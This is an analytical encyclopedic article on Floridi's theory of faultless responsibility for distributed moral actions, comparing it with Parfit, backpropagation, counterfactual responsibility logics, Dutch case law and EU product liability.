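# Floridi's faultless responsibility for distributed moral actions

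## Why neutral actions can cause harm for which no one is at fault

Faultless responsibility is a proposal in moral philosophy about outcomes that many agents cause together and that perhaps none of them intended. In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi asked who is responsible when people, computer programs and teams of both interact in ways that are individually morally neutral but together produce something good or bad. He answered that every agent that helped cause the outcome is fully responsible for it by default, whatever it intended or knew, unless it can show grounds for exemption. The proposal adapts backpropagation (the method of training a neural network by working backwards from the output error), strict liability in law, and the concept of common knowledge from logic.

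Faultless responsibility conflicts with the usual conditions of moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three that most accounts share. A person must have a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it. She must know, or be able to consider, what her actions might lead to. And she must be free to choose what she does. Floridi keeps the causal connection but makes responsibility independent of what the person knew or intended.

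The usual conditions for responsibility are hard to apply when many people contribute to an outcome, even if plenty of them did something wrong. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients over two years and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports, but still thought it hard to blame a single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Floridi addresses a narrower case, in which every contribution is unobjectionable taken alone but together they cause harm, as if the overdoses had happened even though nobody had skimped on the testing or ignored a report.

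### Distributed moral actions

Floridi calls a morally good or bad result of individually neutral interactions a distributed moral action. He developed the idea in an earlier paper, *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2012), by analogy with distributed knowledge in logic. Suppose A knows only that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it (P ∨ Q), and B knows only that the car is not in the garage (¬P). Neither knows that Jill has taken the car (Q), but it follows from what they know together. Floridi suggests that a group's action can likewise have a moral value that no member's action has.

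The analogy explains the idea but does little to prove it. Q follows by logic alone from what A and B know, whereas the moral value of a combined action depends on what the separate actions cause and on how large an effect must be to count morally. Every action has some consequences, so a consequentialist (someone who judges actions by their results) seems forced to treat even scratching one's head or opening a car door as a moral matter. To avoid this, Floridi stipulates that an action stays neutral unless its effects cross a threshold for good or one for evil. An action can fall short because it has no moral value, because it has too little, or because other actions cancel it out.

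Most actions stay morally neutral, a tendency Floridi calls moral inertia. Surroundings can also absorb bad conduct. A driver who speeds on a motorway may hurt nobody because the rest of the system tolerates the fault, though relying on that is irresponsible. Small actions stop being neutral when their combined effect crosses a threshold, but Floridi doesn't specify how high the thresholds are.

Most of the examples in his earlier paper are cheerful. The Co-operative Bank in Britain offered credit cards linked to charities. The charity received £15 for each account opened, another £2.50 if the customer used the card within six months, and 25p for every £100 spent. Spending £4,000 on the card in a year would have raised £10. Between 1994 and 2007, the cards linked to Oxfam raised about £3 million for the charity.

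The charity card illustrates aggregation clearly but is a slightly awkward example of neutrality, because choosing the card looks like a small good deed and the bank designed the scheme so that the small sums would add up. The tragedy of the commons, which Floridi gives as the standard negative case, fits better. Each herder grazes a few more animals on a shared pasture, and although no single herder's animals make much difference, together they ruin the pasture.

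Neither case is one of collective responsibility in the traditional sense, where a whole group is held responsible for what some of its members did, sometimes even when the others had no part in it. Floridi illustrates that sense with the biblical proverb in which fathers eat sour grapes and their children's teeth suffer. In such cases, someone's action was already wrong before it was combined with anyone else's. Dividing the blame may be hard in practice, and perhaps unfair, but he sees no conceptual puzzle in it. He also leaves out actions that are individually *good* but together cause harm, because he thinks his mechanism extends to them easily. That may be too quick, since holding people responsible for the side effects of their generosity could discourage them from being generous.

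### Why intention does not carry over

The commons shows that a combination of neutral actions need not be neutral. Floridi traces ethics' neglect of such cases to the habit of treating moral value as stable. People assume that a good or evil act remains so whatever results from it, and likewise that if actions a and b are neutral, their combination C = a + b must be neutral too. Floridi thinks they reach this false conclusion by reasoning correctly from a bad premise, that ethics should concern itself only with the intentional side of actions.

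Intention, he points out, is not closed under causal implication. If it were, anyone who meant to do something would thereby mean everything it caused. Write M(A, a) for "A means to cause a" and K(a, b) for "a causes b". He denies two rules, one for a single agent and one for several:

(i) ¬[(M(A, a) ∧ K(a, b)) → M(A, b)]

(ii) ¬[(M(A, a) ∧ M(B, b) ∧ K(a ∧ b, C)) → M(AB, C)]

In words, Alice may mean to open a window, and the open window may wake the baby, without her meaning to wake the baby. And if Alice means to cause one thing and Bob another, and the two together cause C, it does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause C. Both denials seem plainly right. From them Floridi reaches his diagnosis of standard ethics in seven steps:

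1. Ethics has traditionally concentrated on allotting punishments and rewards to individuals, for social, legal and religious reasons, and has paid less attention to allotting risks of harm to an environment.
2. That task requires someone to attribute responsibility to individuals.
3. Attributing responsibility to individuals requires finding their intentions. Blame for unintended actions would be arbitrary, no better than a lottery, and could not guide anyone's choices.
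4. Intention is not closed under causal implication, so a distributed moral action C is not intentional.
5. No agent whose neutral actions brought about C therefore counts as responsible for it.
6. Nobody can fairly be liable to punishment, or eligible for reward, on account of C.
7. Evaluating individual agents is supposed to be the whole point of ethical analysis, so standard ethics does not focus on responsibility for such outcomes.

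The formulas don't establish step 4, that Alice and Bob do not intend C. If intention is not closed, it follows only that they need not intend it. Some of the Oxfam cardholders, for example, presumably did want their spending to help raise a large sum. Restricting the argument to outcomes that nobody intended would fix this, but it would exclude some of Floridi's own examples.

Step 3 is the more serious difficulty. The usual conditions are causation, knowledge and freedom, and a person can meet all three without intending the result. People blame a driver who glances at her phone and unintentionally hits a cyclist. If the herders can see the grass thinning, each knows roughly what will happen and could take animals off the pasture. An ethics that recognises carelessness and foresight can find fault with them. The seven steps are most convincing where the contributors neither intended the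 harm nor could reasonably have foreseen it.

### Ranking outcomes without knowing who acted

Floridi's solution is to stop starting with the agent. To show that this makes sense, he uses what he calls a sandbox, a software developer's term for an isolated place to test code. His sandbox is a finite-state automaton, a type of model that can describe a vending machine, which changes state when someone pays and chooses a drink. It has four states, S1 to S4, three possible actions, and a rule f: S × A → S that gives the next state for each combination of current state and action. He stipulates that S1 is evil, S2 and S3 are neutral, and S4 is good.

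An observer who saw only this system's states could still tell whether things had got better or worse. A move from S1 to S4 is an improvement regardless of who caused it or why. Floridi uses this point to distinguish three things ethics can focus on, which he compares to the cook, the cooking and the cooked. Virtue ethics focuses on the agent's character and plans. Duty-based and consequentialist theories, in his classification, focus on the action. A patient-oriented ethics focuses on the state of whoever or whatever is affected.

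The sandbox shows that outcomes can be better or worse regardless of intentions, given some account of value, which Floridi assumes but does not supply. The setup all but guarantees this result, because the rule f takes only a state and an action as inputs, not a motive, and the values are stipulated. Consequentialists would have accepted the point without the sandbox, since they already rank outcomes this way.

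Ranking outcomes does not by itself establish who is responsible for them. A flood can take a town from S4 to S1, leaving everyone in it worse off, without anyone being answerable. In 2004 Floridi and J. W. Sanders had distinguished being the source of a harm from being responsible for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that a dog or a program can be morally accountable without being morally responsible. Accountable here means that people may correct it or, in the program's case, delete it. To get from causing a harm to being responsible for it, Floridi's 2016 proposal relies on his procedure for passing responsibility back from the outcome to the agents.

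### Parfit on what people do together

Derek Parfit's work, which Floridi's 2016 paper does not discuss, raises doubt about whether standard ethics overlooks these cases. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gave a chapter to mistakes people make about the morality of combined effects. One mistake is to think that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act count. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Given what Y did, X made no difference, and the same goes for Y. Looking at each act alone would imply that neither did wrong, which is absurd. Parfit's remedy is a principle he labels (C7), under which an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

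Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, observes that Parfit's argument here rests mainly on intuitions about harms that had more causes than they needed. X and Y are also would-be murderers, so their acts are not neutral. Parfit's fishermen are much closer to Floridi's topic. Many people fish a large lake, and each can catch more for a few seasons if he does not limit his catch. Each fisherman's extra fishing barely affects what any other catches, and they all believe that such trivial effects do not matter morally. After a few seasons the catch collapses and they cannot feed their children, though no one intended this. Parfit concludes that each fisherman acts wrongly if he knows the facts and does not restrict his catch.

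So at least one prominent moral theory can derive individual wrongdoing from unintended collective harm, contrary to the claim in steps 3 to 5 that standard ethics cannot. For Parfit, the group that causes a harm is the smallest set of people who would have prevented it by all behaving differently. This excludes bystanders whose behaviour was irrelevant. He concedes that the rule sometimes fails to pick out a single group, as when five people stand on a platform to raise a lift full of trapped miners and any four would have been enough. Anyone who tries to identify "the network" that caused an outcome will face the same problem.

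But Parfit and Floridi largely agree about *everyday* moral thinking. Parfit held that common-sense morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does great harm gives somebody an obvious reason to complain, and that it goes wrong once each person can slightly affect thousands of strangers. Floridi's charge against "standard ethics" is fair if the term means common-sense morality, but overstated if it means moral philosophy as of 2016.

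Parfit later changed his mind about part of this. In the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that moral theory never needs to appeal to what groups together do, because the effects of single acts are enough. In the shooting case, he now said that X and Y together acted wrongly in the objective sense (judged by all the facts) but that neither did so individually. Whether each deserves blame depends instead on what he intended and had reason to believe. Both attempted murder, so both may be fully to blame. Parfit added that blame is not a fixed quantity to divide among the participants, so two murderers do not deserve half each. Floridi likewise gives each agent the whole responsibility by default.

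The revised view makes it harder to call an action "neutral". In Parfit's example of commuters, one more car on a crowded road might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. No one would notice the delay, but it adds up to more than half an hour, and Parfit thought it a serious mistake to ignore an effect because it is spread over many people. Floridi's thresholds seem to encourage that mistake. If the threshold applies to the effect on each person, the drive to work is neutral and the traffic jam is a distributed moral action. If it applies to the drive's total effect, the drive may well be wrong in the first place, and the same could be true of much overfishing and overgrazing. Floridi would then be left with fewer cases than he supposes, chiefly those in which one agent's contribution makes no difference, or does harm only in a combination that the agent had no reason to expect.

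Parfit assigns no blame in that last kind of case. His principle about people who jointly cause suffering applies only when each of them knows the relevant facts and believes that enough others will act the same way. In the 1988 draft he allows that an act can be objectively wrong when nobody could have foreseen its consequences, but he insists that the person who does it is not to blame. If every member of a group is blameless, the group cannot deserve blame either. Floridi would still treat each member as fully responsible by default, provided they helped to cause the result.

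## How responsibility is passed back to every agent in the network

Floridi calls an agent responsible for a state of the world if the agent is a causal source of that state and is therefore morally answerable for it, meaning open to blame if the state is bad and to praise if it is good. He distinguishes this from legal liability, since an answerable agent need not face any penalty, and from being in charge of something, as a lifeguard is responsible for a pool before anyone gets into trouble.

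The step from "source" to "answerable" is large, and Floridi supports it only by assuming that the agents can learn from what they did and change how they behave. He states this assumption as three conditions. The agents must be autonomous, at least in the minimal sense of regulating their own actions to a significant extent. They must interact with each other and with their surroundings, and they must be able to learn from those interactions by changing the rules they act on. He thinks most people meet these conditions, as do some programs and some teams of people and programs. He mentions Wikipedia as a mixed network, where bots made about 15% of all edits in 2014.

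These conditions suit a proposal that aims at improvement, because holding something responsible achieves little if it cannot change. But they are weak grounds for blame. A two-year-old and a dog both regulate their own actions to some extent, interact with people and learn from them. Floridi, who with Sanders had not gone as far as calling a dog responsible, might answer that neither is autonomous enough, but he doesn't say how much autonomy is enough.

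### The five steps

Floridi pictures a society as a neural network with several layers. History enters on one side: circumstances, earlier choices, old plans and whatever information people have. The agents in the middle act and interact, and the network's output is a distributed moral action. He calls this forward propagation. Allocating responsibility means working in the other direction, from the outcome to the agents. He states the procedure abstractly, in five steps, but the overgrazed pasture can serve as an illustration:

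- (a) Identify the distributed moral action, Cₙ. The pasture is bare.
- (b) Identify the network N that caused Cₙ. It consists of the ten herders whose animals grazed there.
- (c) Pass responsibility back, so that each agent in N is by default equally and maximally responsible for Cₙ. Each herder answers for the whole pasture, not for a tenth of it.
- (d) Correct Cₙ into Cₙ₊₁. The village limits the number of animals.
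- (e) Repeat (a) to (d) until the outcome is satisfactory. If the grass is still thin next summer, the village lowers the limit.

Step (c) resembles strict liability, which is legal liability without proof of intention or negligence. The step assigns responsibility to each agent, not to the network as a whole in the way that a company is held responsible for its employees' actions.

Step (d) needs a counterpart to the changes in connection strength in a neural network. Floridi lists laws, rules, codes of conduct, nudges (small changes to how choices are presented to people), incentives and disincentives. Step (e) may be unnecessary if all the agents know beforehand that responsibility will come back to them, and restrain themselves and each other.

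Floridi regards steps (a) and (b) as conceptually uncontroversial, though difficult and perhaps sometimes impossible to carry out. This seems optimistic given Parfit's lift, where knowing all the facts does not settle whom to include in N. Floridi also writes that it no longer matters which agent does what, or why. The agents' reasons can be ignored, but what they did still matters, because step (b) has to separate the herders from their neighbours who kept no animals.

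The procedure also requires a later outcome of the same kind, Cₙ₊₁, because nobody can correct an outcome that has already happened. Traffic meets this requirement, and so do pastures that grow back. If the herders have destroyed the soil for good, the village has nothing left to adjust, and the procedure stops at step (c), with ten people held responsible.

### How backpropagation differs

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines backpropagation as computing the gradient of a neural network's loss with respect to every weight. The loss measures how wrong the output is. A weight is the strength of one connection, and its gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. Researchers call the underlying problem credit assignment, and *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of learning methods, compares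 it to asking which moves did most to win or lose a game of chess.

A small worked example, which is not Floridi's, makes the comparison easier. Three agents with activity levels h = (1, 3, 0) feed into one output:

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃

Every weight starts at 0.5, so y = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. The target is 0 and the loss is y²/2 = 2. The gradient for each weight is y × hᵢ, which follows the pattern *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) gives as "gradient = error × input". The three gradients are therefore 2, 6 and 0. One training step at a learning rate of 0.1 subtracts a tenth of each gradient from its weight, and the new output is 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0, which matches the target.

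| Agent | Activity | Gradient | Weight after one step | Responsibility under Floridi's default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | full |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | −0.1 | full |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | none, once it shows it took no part |

Backpropagation gives each link its own correction, and the second link's is three times the first's. Floridi's procedure makes the first two agents fully responsible and excuses the third. The two methods agree only about the third agent, which did nothing. Adding more layers would not bring them closer, because the corrections would still be unequal. To get a unit's error signal in a deeper network, backpropagation multiplies each signal from the next layer by the strength of its connection, adds the results, and scales the total by the unit's own sensitivity.

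The difference matters for step (d), because calling an agent "fully responsible" doesn't specify how much it should change. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each correct for the whole error of 2. The output then falls by 4, to −2, which is as far from the target as before. Equal treatment can work here, since lowering both weights by 0.5 also brings the output to 0, but someone has to look at the whole network to find that figure. Even a graded correction can be too large. Floridi describes training as subtracting the derivative itself from each weight, without mentioning a learning rate, and in this example that would change the output from 2 to −18.

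Floridi borrows backpropagation's repetition and its direction, from outcome back to agents, but not its rule for dividing up the correction. That is reasonable, since he presents his proposal as an adaptation, but it means that backpropagation's success in training networks is not evidence that holding every agent equally and fully responsible would improve a society.

Backpropagation also needs more information than a society usually has. Someone must have chosen the loss, and according to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), the method has to store every unit's activity from the forward pass and reuse the exact forward weights on the way back. An engineer training an artificial network has all of this. Floridi leaves open how to rank outcomes, and regards this as an advantage. The same mechanism could push his four-state sandbox from the good state to the evil one, so he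 places it in what he calls infraethics, the arrangements that are neither good nor bad in themselves but make good or bad conduct easier. He leaves the theory of causation to future work, though he leans towards treating a cause as a sufficient condition for its effect, relative to the purpose of the inquiry.

According to Floridi, agents who meet the three conditions form a network that can learn any mapping from history to outcomes. The conditions don't support so strong a claim. For example, ten herders who learn from experience may each learn to graze more animals before the others do.

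### The cyclists and the boats

Floridi illustrates the procedure with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side (Verkeersrecht, 2022). Suppose that Alice and Bob are doing so when Carol pulls up on their left. Any two of them would be safe, but three abreast are a hazard. In 1948 the court held all three riders in such a case entirely responsible, not just the last to join, because each could very easily put the situation right.

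The other case concerned the Merwede, a river where the law let boats lie up to three abreast outside the harbours. A fourth boat tied up alongside three others. In 1931 the court ruled that only the fourth was responsible, since the other three would have found it much harder to put things right.

The boats don't fit the exemption Floridi attaches to his default. He says that an agent may bear less responsibility, or none, if it can show that it wasn't involved in the interactions leading to C. The first three boats were involved, since, as he acknowledges, it takes four boats to make a row of four. By his rule, all four should have been fully responsible, but the court excused three of them because there was little they could easily do.

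Being able to avoid the harm is therefore a condition of responsibility again, much like control and freedom in the usual accounts. Floridi does not apply this condition in every case, because he also accepts tragic cases in which someone is responsible for an outcome she could not have prevented. But he gives no test for telling a tragic case from one like the boats, so the exemption clause is incomplete.

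The cyclist example is open to a different doubt, because it can be explained without a theory of faultless responsibility. Alice can see that there are three of them, ought to know the rule, and has brakes, so if she keeps riding, she is at fault in the ordinary way. The example would test the theory if Carol had come up quietly from behind and Alice hadn't noticed her. But then the court's reason would no longer apply to Alice, because she couldn't easily correct a situation she didn't know about.

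Floridi allows for intermediate cases, where responsibility is proportional to each agent's ability to avoid the outcome. For example, one of the three boats might have been able to move easily, or the two cyclists might be chained together and on their way to a locksmith when a third rider joins them. He places such cases between the original boat case, where the earlier arrivals bear no responsibility, and the original cyclist case, where every rider is fully responsible.

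Floridi offers no formula for each agent's share of responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives one for a similar problem, though not as an account of moral responsibility. Two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, and they will collide unless at least one stops. The first car has an 80% chance of stopping if it brakes, and the second has a 40% chance. If both braked, the risk of a crash would be 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Neither brakes, and they crash.

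Mu and Najib give each car its Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result. A car's value here is how much its failure to brake raises the risk, averaged over the cases where the other car brakes and where it does not. The first car's failure raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second car brakes and from 0.2 to 1 if it does not, an average increase of 0.64. The second car's failure raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.2 if the first car brakes and from 0.6 to 1 if it does not, an average increase of 0.24. The two shares add up to 0.88, all the risk the cars could have removed by braking.

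The car with the greater ability to stop gets the larger share, as Floridi's allowance would suggest. But the shares are not strictly proportional to ability, since the first car is twice as likely to stop but has more than two and a half times the responsibility. The shares also divide a fixed total, whereas under Floridi's default each car would bear full responsibility. An agent can't bear both full responsibility and only a share of it, so the default applies to fewer cases as more of them call for proportional shares.

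### Responsibility for what one could have prevented

A rival rule makes the ability to prevent harm the entire test. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, hold an agent counterfactually responsible for a bad outcome if it had a strategy that would have *guaranteed* avoiding that outcome, whatever the other agents did. When agents act in a fixed order from 1 to n, they write this as

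Rᵢ = ¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

Here γ means that the agents have avoided the harm, and vᵢ is agent i's choice. Under the formula, agent i is responsible if the harm occurred and, after the earlier agents had acted, i could have made a choice that would have prevented it whatever later agents chose.

Their main example has two factories, A and B, beside a river where 15 kg of pollutant will kill the fish. Both factories dump everything they have stored, and the fish die. Who is responsible depends on the amounts and on the rule:

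| Pollutant dumped | Counterfactual rule | Floridi's default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 20 kg, B 10 kg | A only | A, and also B if adding to the total counts as causing the deaths |
| A 10 kg, B 10 kg | A and B | A and B |
| A 20 kg, B 20 kg, at the same time | neither | A and B |

In the first case, A could have saved the fish by holding back, but B could not, because A's 20 kg was enough to kill them. B still added a third of the pollutant, and whether that makes B fully responsible under Floridi's default depends on which theory of causation is used, which he leaves open. In the second case, either factory could have saved the fish. In the third, neither could, since the other might still have dumped a lethal amount.

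Only the case with 10 kg each is strictly a distributed moral action, because only there is each factory's dumping harmless taken alone. The two rules agree in that case, but they give different results when there are more contributors than the harm requires. If a third factory, C, dumps another 10 kg at the same time, each contribution is still harmless alone, but no factory could have guaranteed the survival of the fish, because the other two dumped 20 kg between them. Under the counterfactual rule nobody is responsible, while under Floridi's default all three are fully responsible. Large pastures and large fisheries usually have more contributors than the harm requires, which counts in favour of his default.

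The counterfactual rule is also stricter than its source, a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed in 1969. Under that principle, people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. A herder could easily have kept his animals at home, but he could not have guaranteed that the grass would survive. Jiang and Naumov mention other work with a looser test, under which an agent is responsible if it failed to take the action most effective in preventing the outcome. Many herders would be responsible under that test. Mohsen and Naumov use the strict version in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), but they acknowledge that Frankfurt himself constructed cases in which the principle gives the wrong answer. In the best-known kind, a man acts entirely of his own accord, while a hidden observer stands ready to force him if he hesitates.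 The man could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible.

Jiang and Naumov fill the gap without making everyone responsible. In their account, an agent is "second-order" responsible for a harm if it could have guaranteed that someone would be counterfactually responsible for any harm that occurred. Suppose the three factories with 10 kg each dump in the order A, B, C, each knowing what the earlier ones did. If either A or B had held back, C could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if they died. So A and B are both second-order responsible. C is not, because the river already held a lethal 20 kg when its turn came. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents act in turn and there is at least one way to avoid the harm, some agent is always responsible at the nth order or lower.

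Holding fewer agents responsible can be an advantage. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) treat shared responsibility for one outcome as a defect, because each agent may blame the others or wait for them to act. Floridi's default of holding every agent in the network responsible creates this defect whenever more than one agent is involved, although he expects the default to make people more careful.

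Another way to close the gap is to change who controls which actions. Mohsen and Naumov describe three factories on three lakes, where each factory must dump its waste into one of the two lakes beside it. One load does no harm, but two loads in the same lake kill its fish. The first factory chooses lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third A or C. If the first picks A and the second picks C, the third kills fish whichever lake it chooses, and no factory had a strategy that guaranteed that the fish would survive. If one company controls the second and third factories, it can send their loads to the two remaining lakes whatever the first factory does. The company can always save the fish, so under the counterfactual rule it is responsible whenever they die.

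## Whether responsibility without fault is fair and changes behaviour

Faultless responsibility resembles strict liability in law, though making people answer for harm they neither intended nor foresaw seems unfair. Floridi points out that strict liability most often covers damage by animals and by defective products. Nobody can sensibly judge a dog's intentions, so the law holds its keeper liable. Liability for a product depends on how the product turned out. Floridi extends this to society by treating the agents who affect a situation as its designers, so he holds them all responsible if the result is bad.

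Floridi distinguishes two reasons for strict liability, that the person caused the damage and that the law has allocated the risk to that person. He mainly adopts the first, and he describes strict liability as an inspiration for his proposal rather than a template.

Floridi's description of strict liability is not quite consistent. In one footnote he writes that the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for any damage it causes, even if the operator can prove his innocence, but he ends the footnote by allowing defendants to escape strict liability by proving their innocence. If proving innocence were a defence, strict liability would only shift the burden of proof to the defendant, and liability would still depend on fault.

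### How European product law differs

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is a current example of liability without fault. It replaces a 1985 law on defective products, counts software as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Injured people do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must presume a defect or causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

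Unlike Floridi's default, the directive requires a defect for liability. Suppose two sound components become dangerous only in combination. The company that combined them may be liable, because the finished product is unsafe. The two component makers are not liable, because a component maker is liable only if its own component was defective and made the product defective. Floridi would hold all three companies fully responsible by default.

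The directive also places liability on manufacturers, importers and, in some circumstances, distributors and online platforms, rather than on everyone who contributed to the harm. It does not make ordinary users liable, and it excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A business can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. So even a no-fault law often exempts businesses from liability for unforeseeable harm, which is the kind Floridi's proposal most needs to cover.

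The two schemes are more alike in how they treat several responsible parties. When more than one business is liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, much as each herder is responsible for the whole pasture. The business that pays can then try to recover money from the others, though no one can pass on a share of the blame in this way.

The European Union justifies liability without fault in the directive's preamble as a fair way to apportion the risks of modern production. Fairness is the second of Floridi's two reasons, and he mostly leaves it aside. This argument fits companies much better than commuters and herders, because companies profit from their products and can insure against accidents and include the premium in the price. The law's acceptance of strict liability therefore gives Floridi only limited support.

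### Warning everyone in advance

Floridi would prefer to prevent the harm, and he relies on common knowledge to do so. Suppose the village council writes privately to each of its ten herders that all ten will answer for the state of the pasture. Each herder now knows the rule, but none knows whether the others do. The council could instead announce the rule at a meeting that all ten attend, which logicians call a public announcement. Each herder would then know the rule, know that the others know it, know that they know he knows it, and so on without end. Floridi acknowledges that publishing a law is not enough, because people may have access to a text without knowing what it means.

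The meeting should be more effective than the letters. A herder who limits his flock alone loses income without saving the grass, so he has more reason to limit it if he can expect the others to do so too. He can also object to a neighbour's extra sheep without first explaining why the sheep concern him.

But people can know that they will all be held responsible without knowing what will cause the harm. The Dutch cyclists know what to avoid because the traffic rule specifies how many may ride side by side. Herders who are told that they will all answer for the pasture still don't know how many sheep it can feed. Announcing shared responsibility therefore helps least when nobody can foresee the combined effect, which is also when ordinary ideas of fault are least useful.

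Floridi also expects that the more people are responsible for a harm, the more likely it is that some of them will call for caution. A standard model in game theory, the volunteer's dilemma, casts doubt on this. Suppose a single warning would prevent the harm. Giving the warning costs a person 10, perhaps in annoyed colleagues, and being responsible for the harm costs 100. Someone acting alone would give the warning. In a group of n people, each would rather that someone else did. If they cannot coordinate and all stay silent with the same probability q, the model settles where speaking and silence cost the same on average:

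10 = 100 × qⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the loss from being held responsible, multiplied by the chance that all the others stay silent too. With two people, each stays silent with probability q = 0.1, so the chance that neither speaks is 1%. With ten people, q rises to about 0.77 and the chance that nobody speaks rises to nearly 8%, so adding people has made a warning less likely.

The same model also supports Floridi's view that each person should be held fully responsible. If the ten divided the responsibility equally, each would risk a loss of only 10. Anyone who gave a warning would then lose as much as it could save them, so nobody would have a reason to give one. When each is fully responsible, the chance of a warning stays above 90%.

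How people would behave under faultless responsibility is an open question. Floridi writes that the Dutch ruling makes cyclists watch out for a third rider, but he cites no study comparing cyclists' behaviour before and after it.

### The objection from unfairness

Floridi raises the objection and calls it reasonable. In part of his answer, he concedes it for the tragic cases, where a person could not have prevented the outcome. He cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré's idea of outcome responsibility, under which a person is responsible for how things turned out simply because she intervened in the world, even if the result was bad luck.

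Honoré's idea helps to explain why an outcome is an agent's in a way that it is not a bystander's, but a further argument is needed to show that she is open to blame for it. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) hold in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that being a cause is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. They warn that treating it as sufficient can make a scapegoat of whoever was closest to the accident. Floridi avoids singling out one person by holding the whole network responsible, but he may then include many more people who did nothing wrong.

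Porter and colleagues suggest a test that could help Floridi decide who belongs to the network. Something counts as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. In Parfit's lift case, all five people on the platform count as causes, because each is a necessary member of some group of four that could have raised the miners.

Floridi also argues that if everyone knows the rule in advance, this at least partly makes up for ignoring their intentions. Advance notice lets people plan, but fining every tenth pedestrian would be unfair even if a town announced it beforehand. Holding people responsible after warning them is fairer if they have a real chance to avoid the outcome, and some people have much less of a chance than others.

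Floridi accepts in a footnote that a highly successful executive can challenge the boss's immoral proposal, or resign in protest, more easily than a young employee can. He replies that someone must judge the circumstances intelligently, and that the two will *feel* differently about their responsibility. But how they feel hardly settles whether they are equally responsible. If the employee's lack of options does reduce her responsibility, then the account again includes freedom of choice, one of the usual conditions for responsibility. The example is also easier than many cases because the proposal is already immoral. When every step is morally neutral, the young employee has nothing obvious to protest against.

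Another objection is that nobody could apply such a scheme. Floridi answers that people already apply a crude version when they blame chief executives, generals and prime ministers for mistakes their subordinates made without their knowledge. He presents his proposal as a refinement that spreads responsibility over everyone relevant instead of concentrating it at the top.

Leaders are commonly held responsible for what their subordinates do, even when the leaders are not at fault, but they are a special case. They accepted the post, usually with pay and authority to match, and answering for subordinates is part of the job. The subordinates did not agree to answer for others, and neither did the commuters in a traffic jam. It is also far easier to name the chief executive than to trace everyone who contributed.

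### Caution and who bears it

Floridi worries that his scheme could make people too careful. Some cyclists might never ride in pairs, in case a third joins them. If a reckless rider joins a pair, the more careful of the two may feel forced to leave. Careful people would then do most to keep everyone safe, as they already do on motorways.

Floridi grants that responsibility without fault distributes the pressure unfairly, but replies that the network can improve even if some agents contribute more than others. He suggests that agents who dislike the result can blame the reckless rider individually, change the incentives (for instance through proportional responsibility), or rely on social pressure, as when the other two cyclists complain to the reckless one about the fine. Blaming the rider relies on ordinary fault again. Complaints may work among three people who can talk to each other, but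 they are less useful among strangers on a motorway.

People may also stop taking part. Floridi imagines a commons that nobody uses, because using it even once might make a person fully responsible for its depletion. Suppose a herder thinks the pasture has a 50% chance of ruin, and that being held fully responsible would mean a loss of 100, so his expected loss is 50. Taking two sheep off the pasture might lower the chance of ruin to 49%, which would reduce his expected loss by 1. Staying away altogether would reduce it by the full 50, so he has a much stronger reason to leave than to graze more carefully.

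Floridi's answer is to design incentives for taking reasonable risks. In economics this might mean insurance, and in ethics he proposes "moral hedging", which would come from a better understanding of one's duty to care for whatever one's actions affect. But an insurer can pay compensation and cannot take over anyone's blame. Understanding or even fulfilling this duty would not protect the herder as long as he has to show that he was not involved. If taking care did protect him, responsibility would depend on fault again.

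### Whether the aim is to blame

Floridi defines a responsible agent as one who is open to blame or praise. Yet in reply to the objection that faultless responsibility is unfair, he writes that its point lies in preventing evil and fostering good, "not in blaming or punishing agents". He also describes his default as *poena sine culpa* (punishment without fault). He does not discuss how to reconcile these statements.

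Floridi's position is consistent if blame is only a means to an end. Parking fines are meant to keep the streets clear, not to make drivers suffer, but drivers still have to pay them. The objection from unfairness remains, however. If blaming a blameless herder would improve the pasture, the village has a reason to blame him, but this does not show that he deserves it.

Alternatively, the scheme might rely on the threat of blame alone, without anyone ever being blamed. The threat would then deter nobody once everyone knew that the blame would never come.

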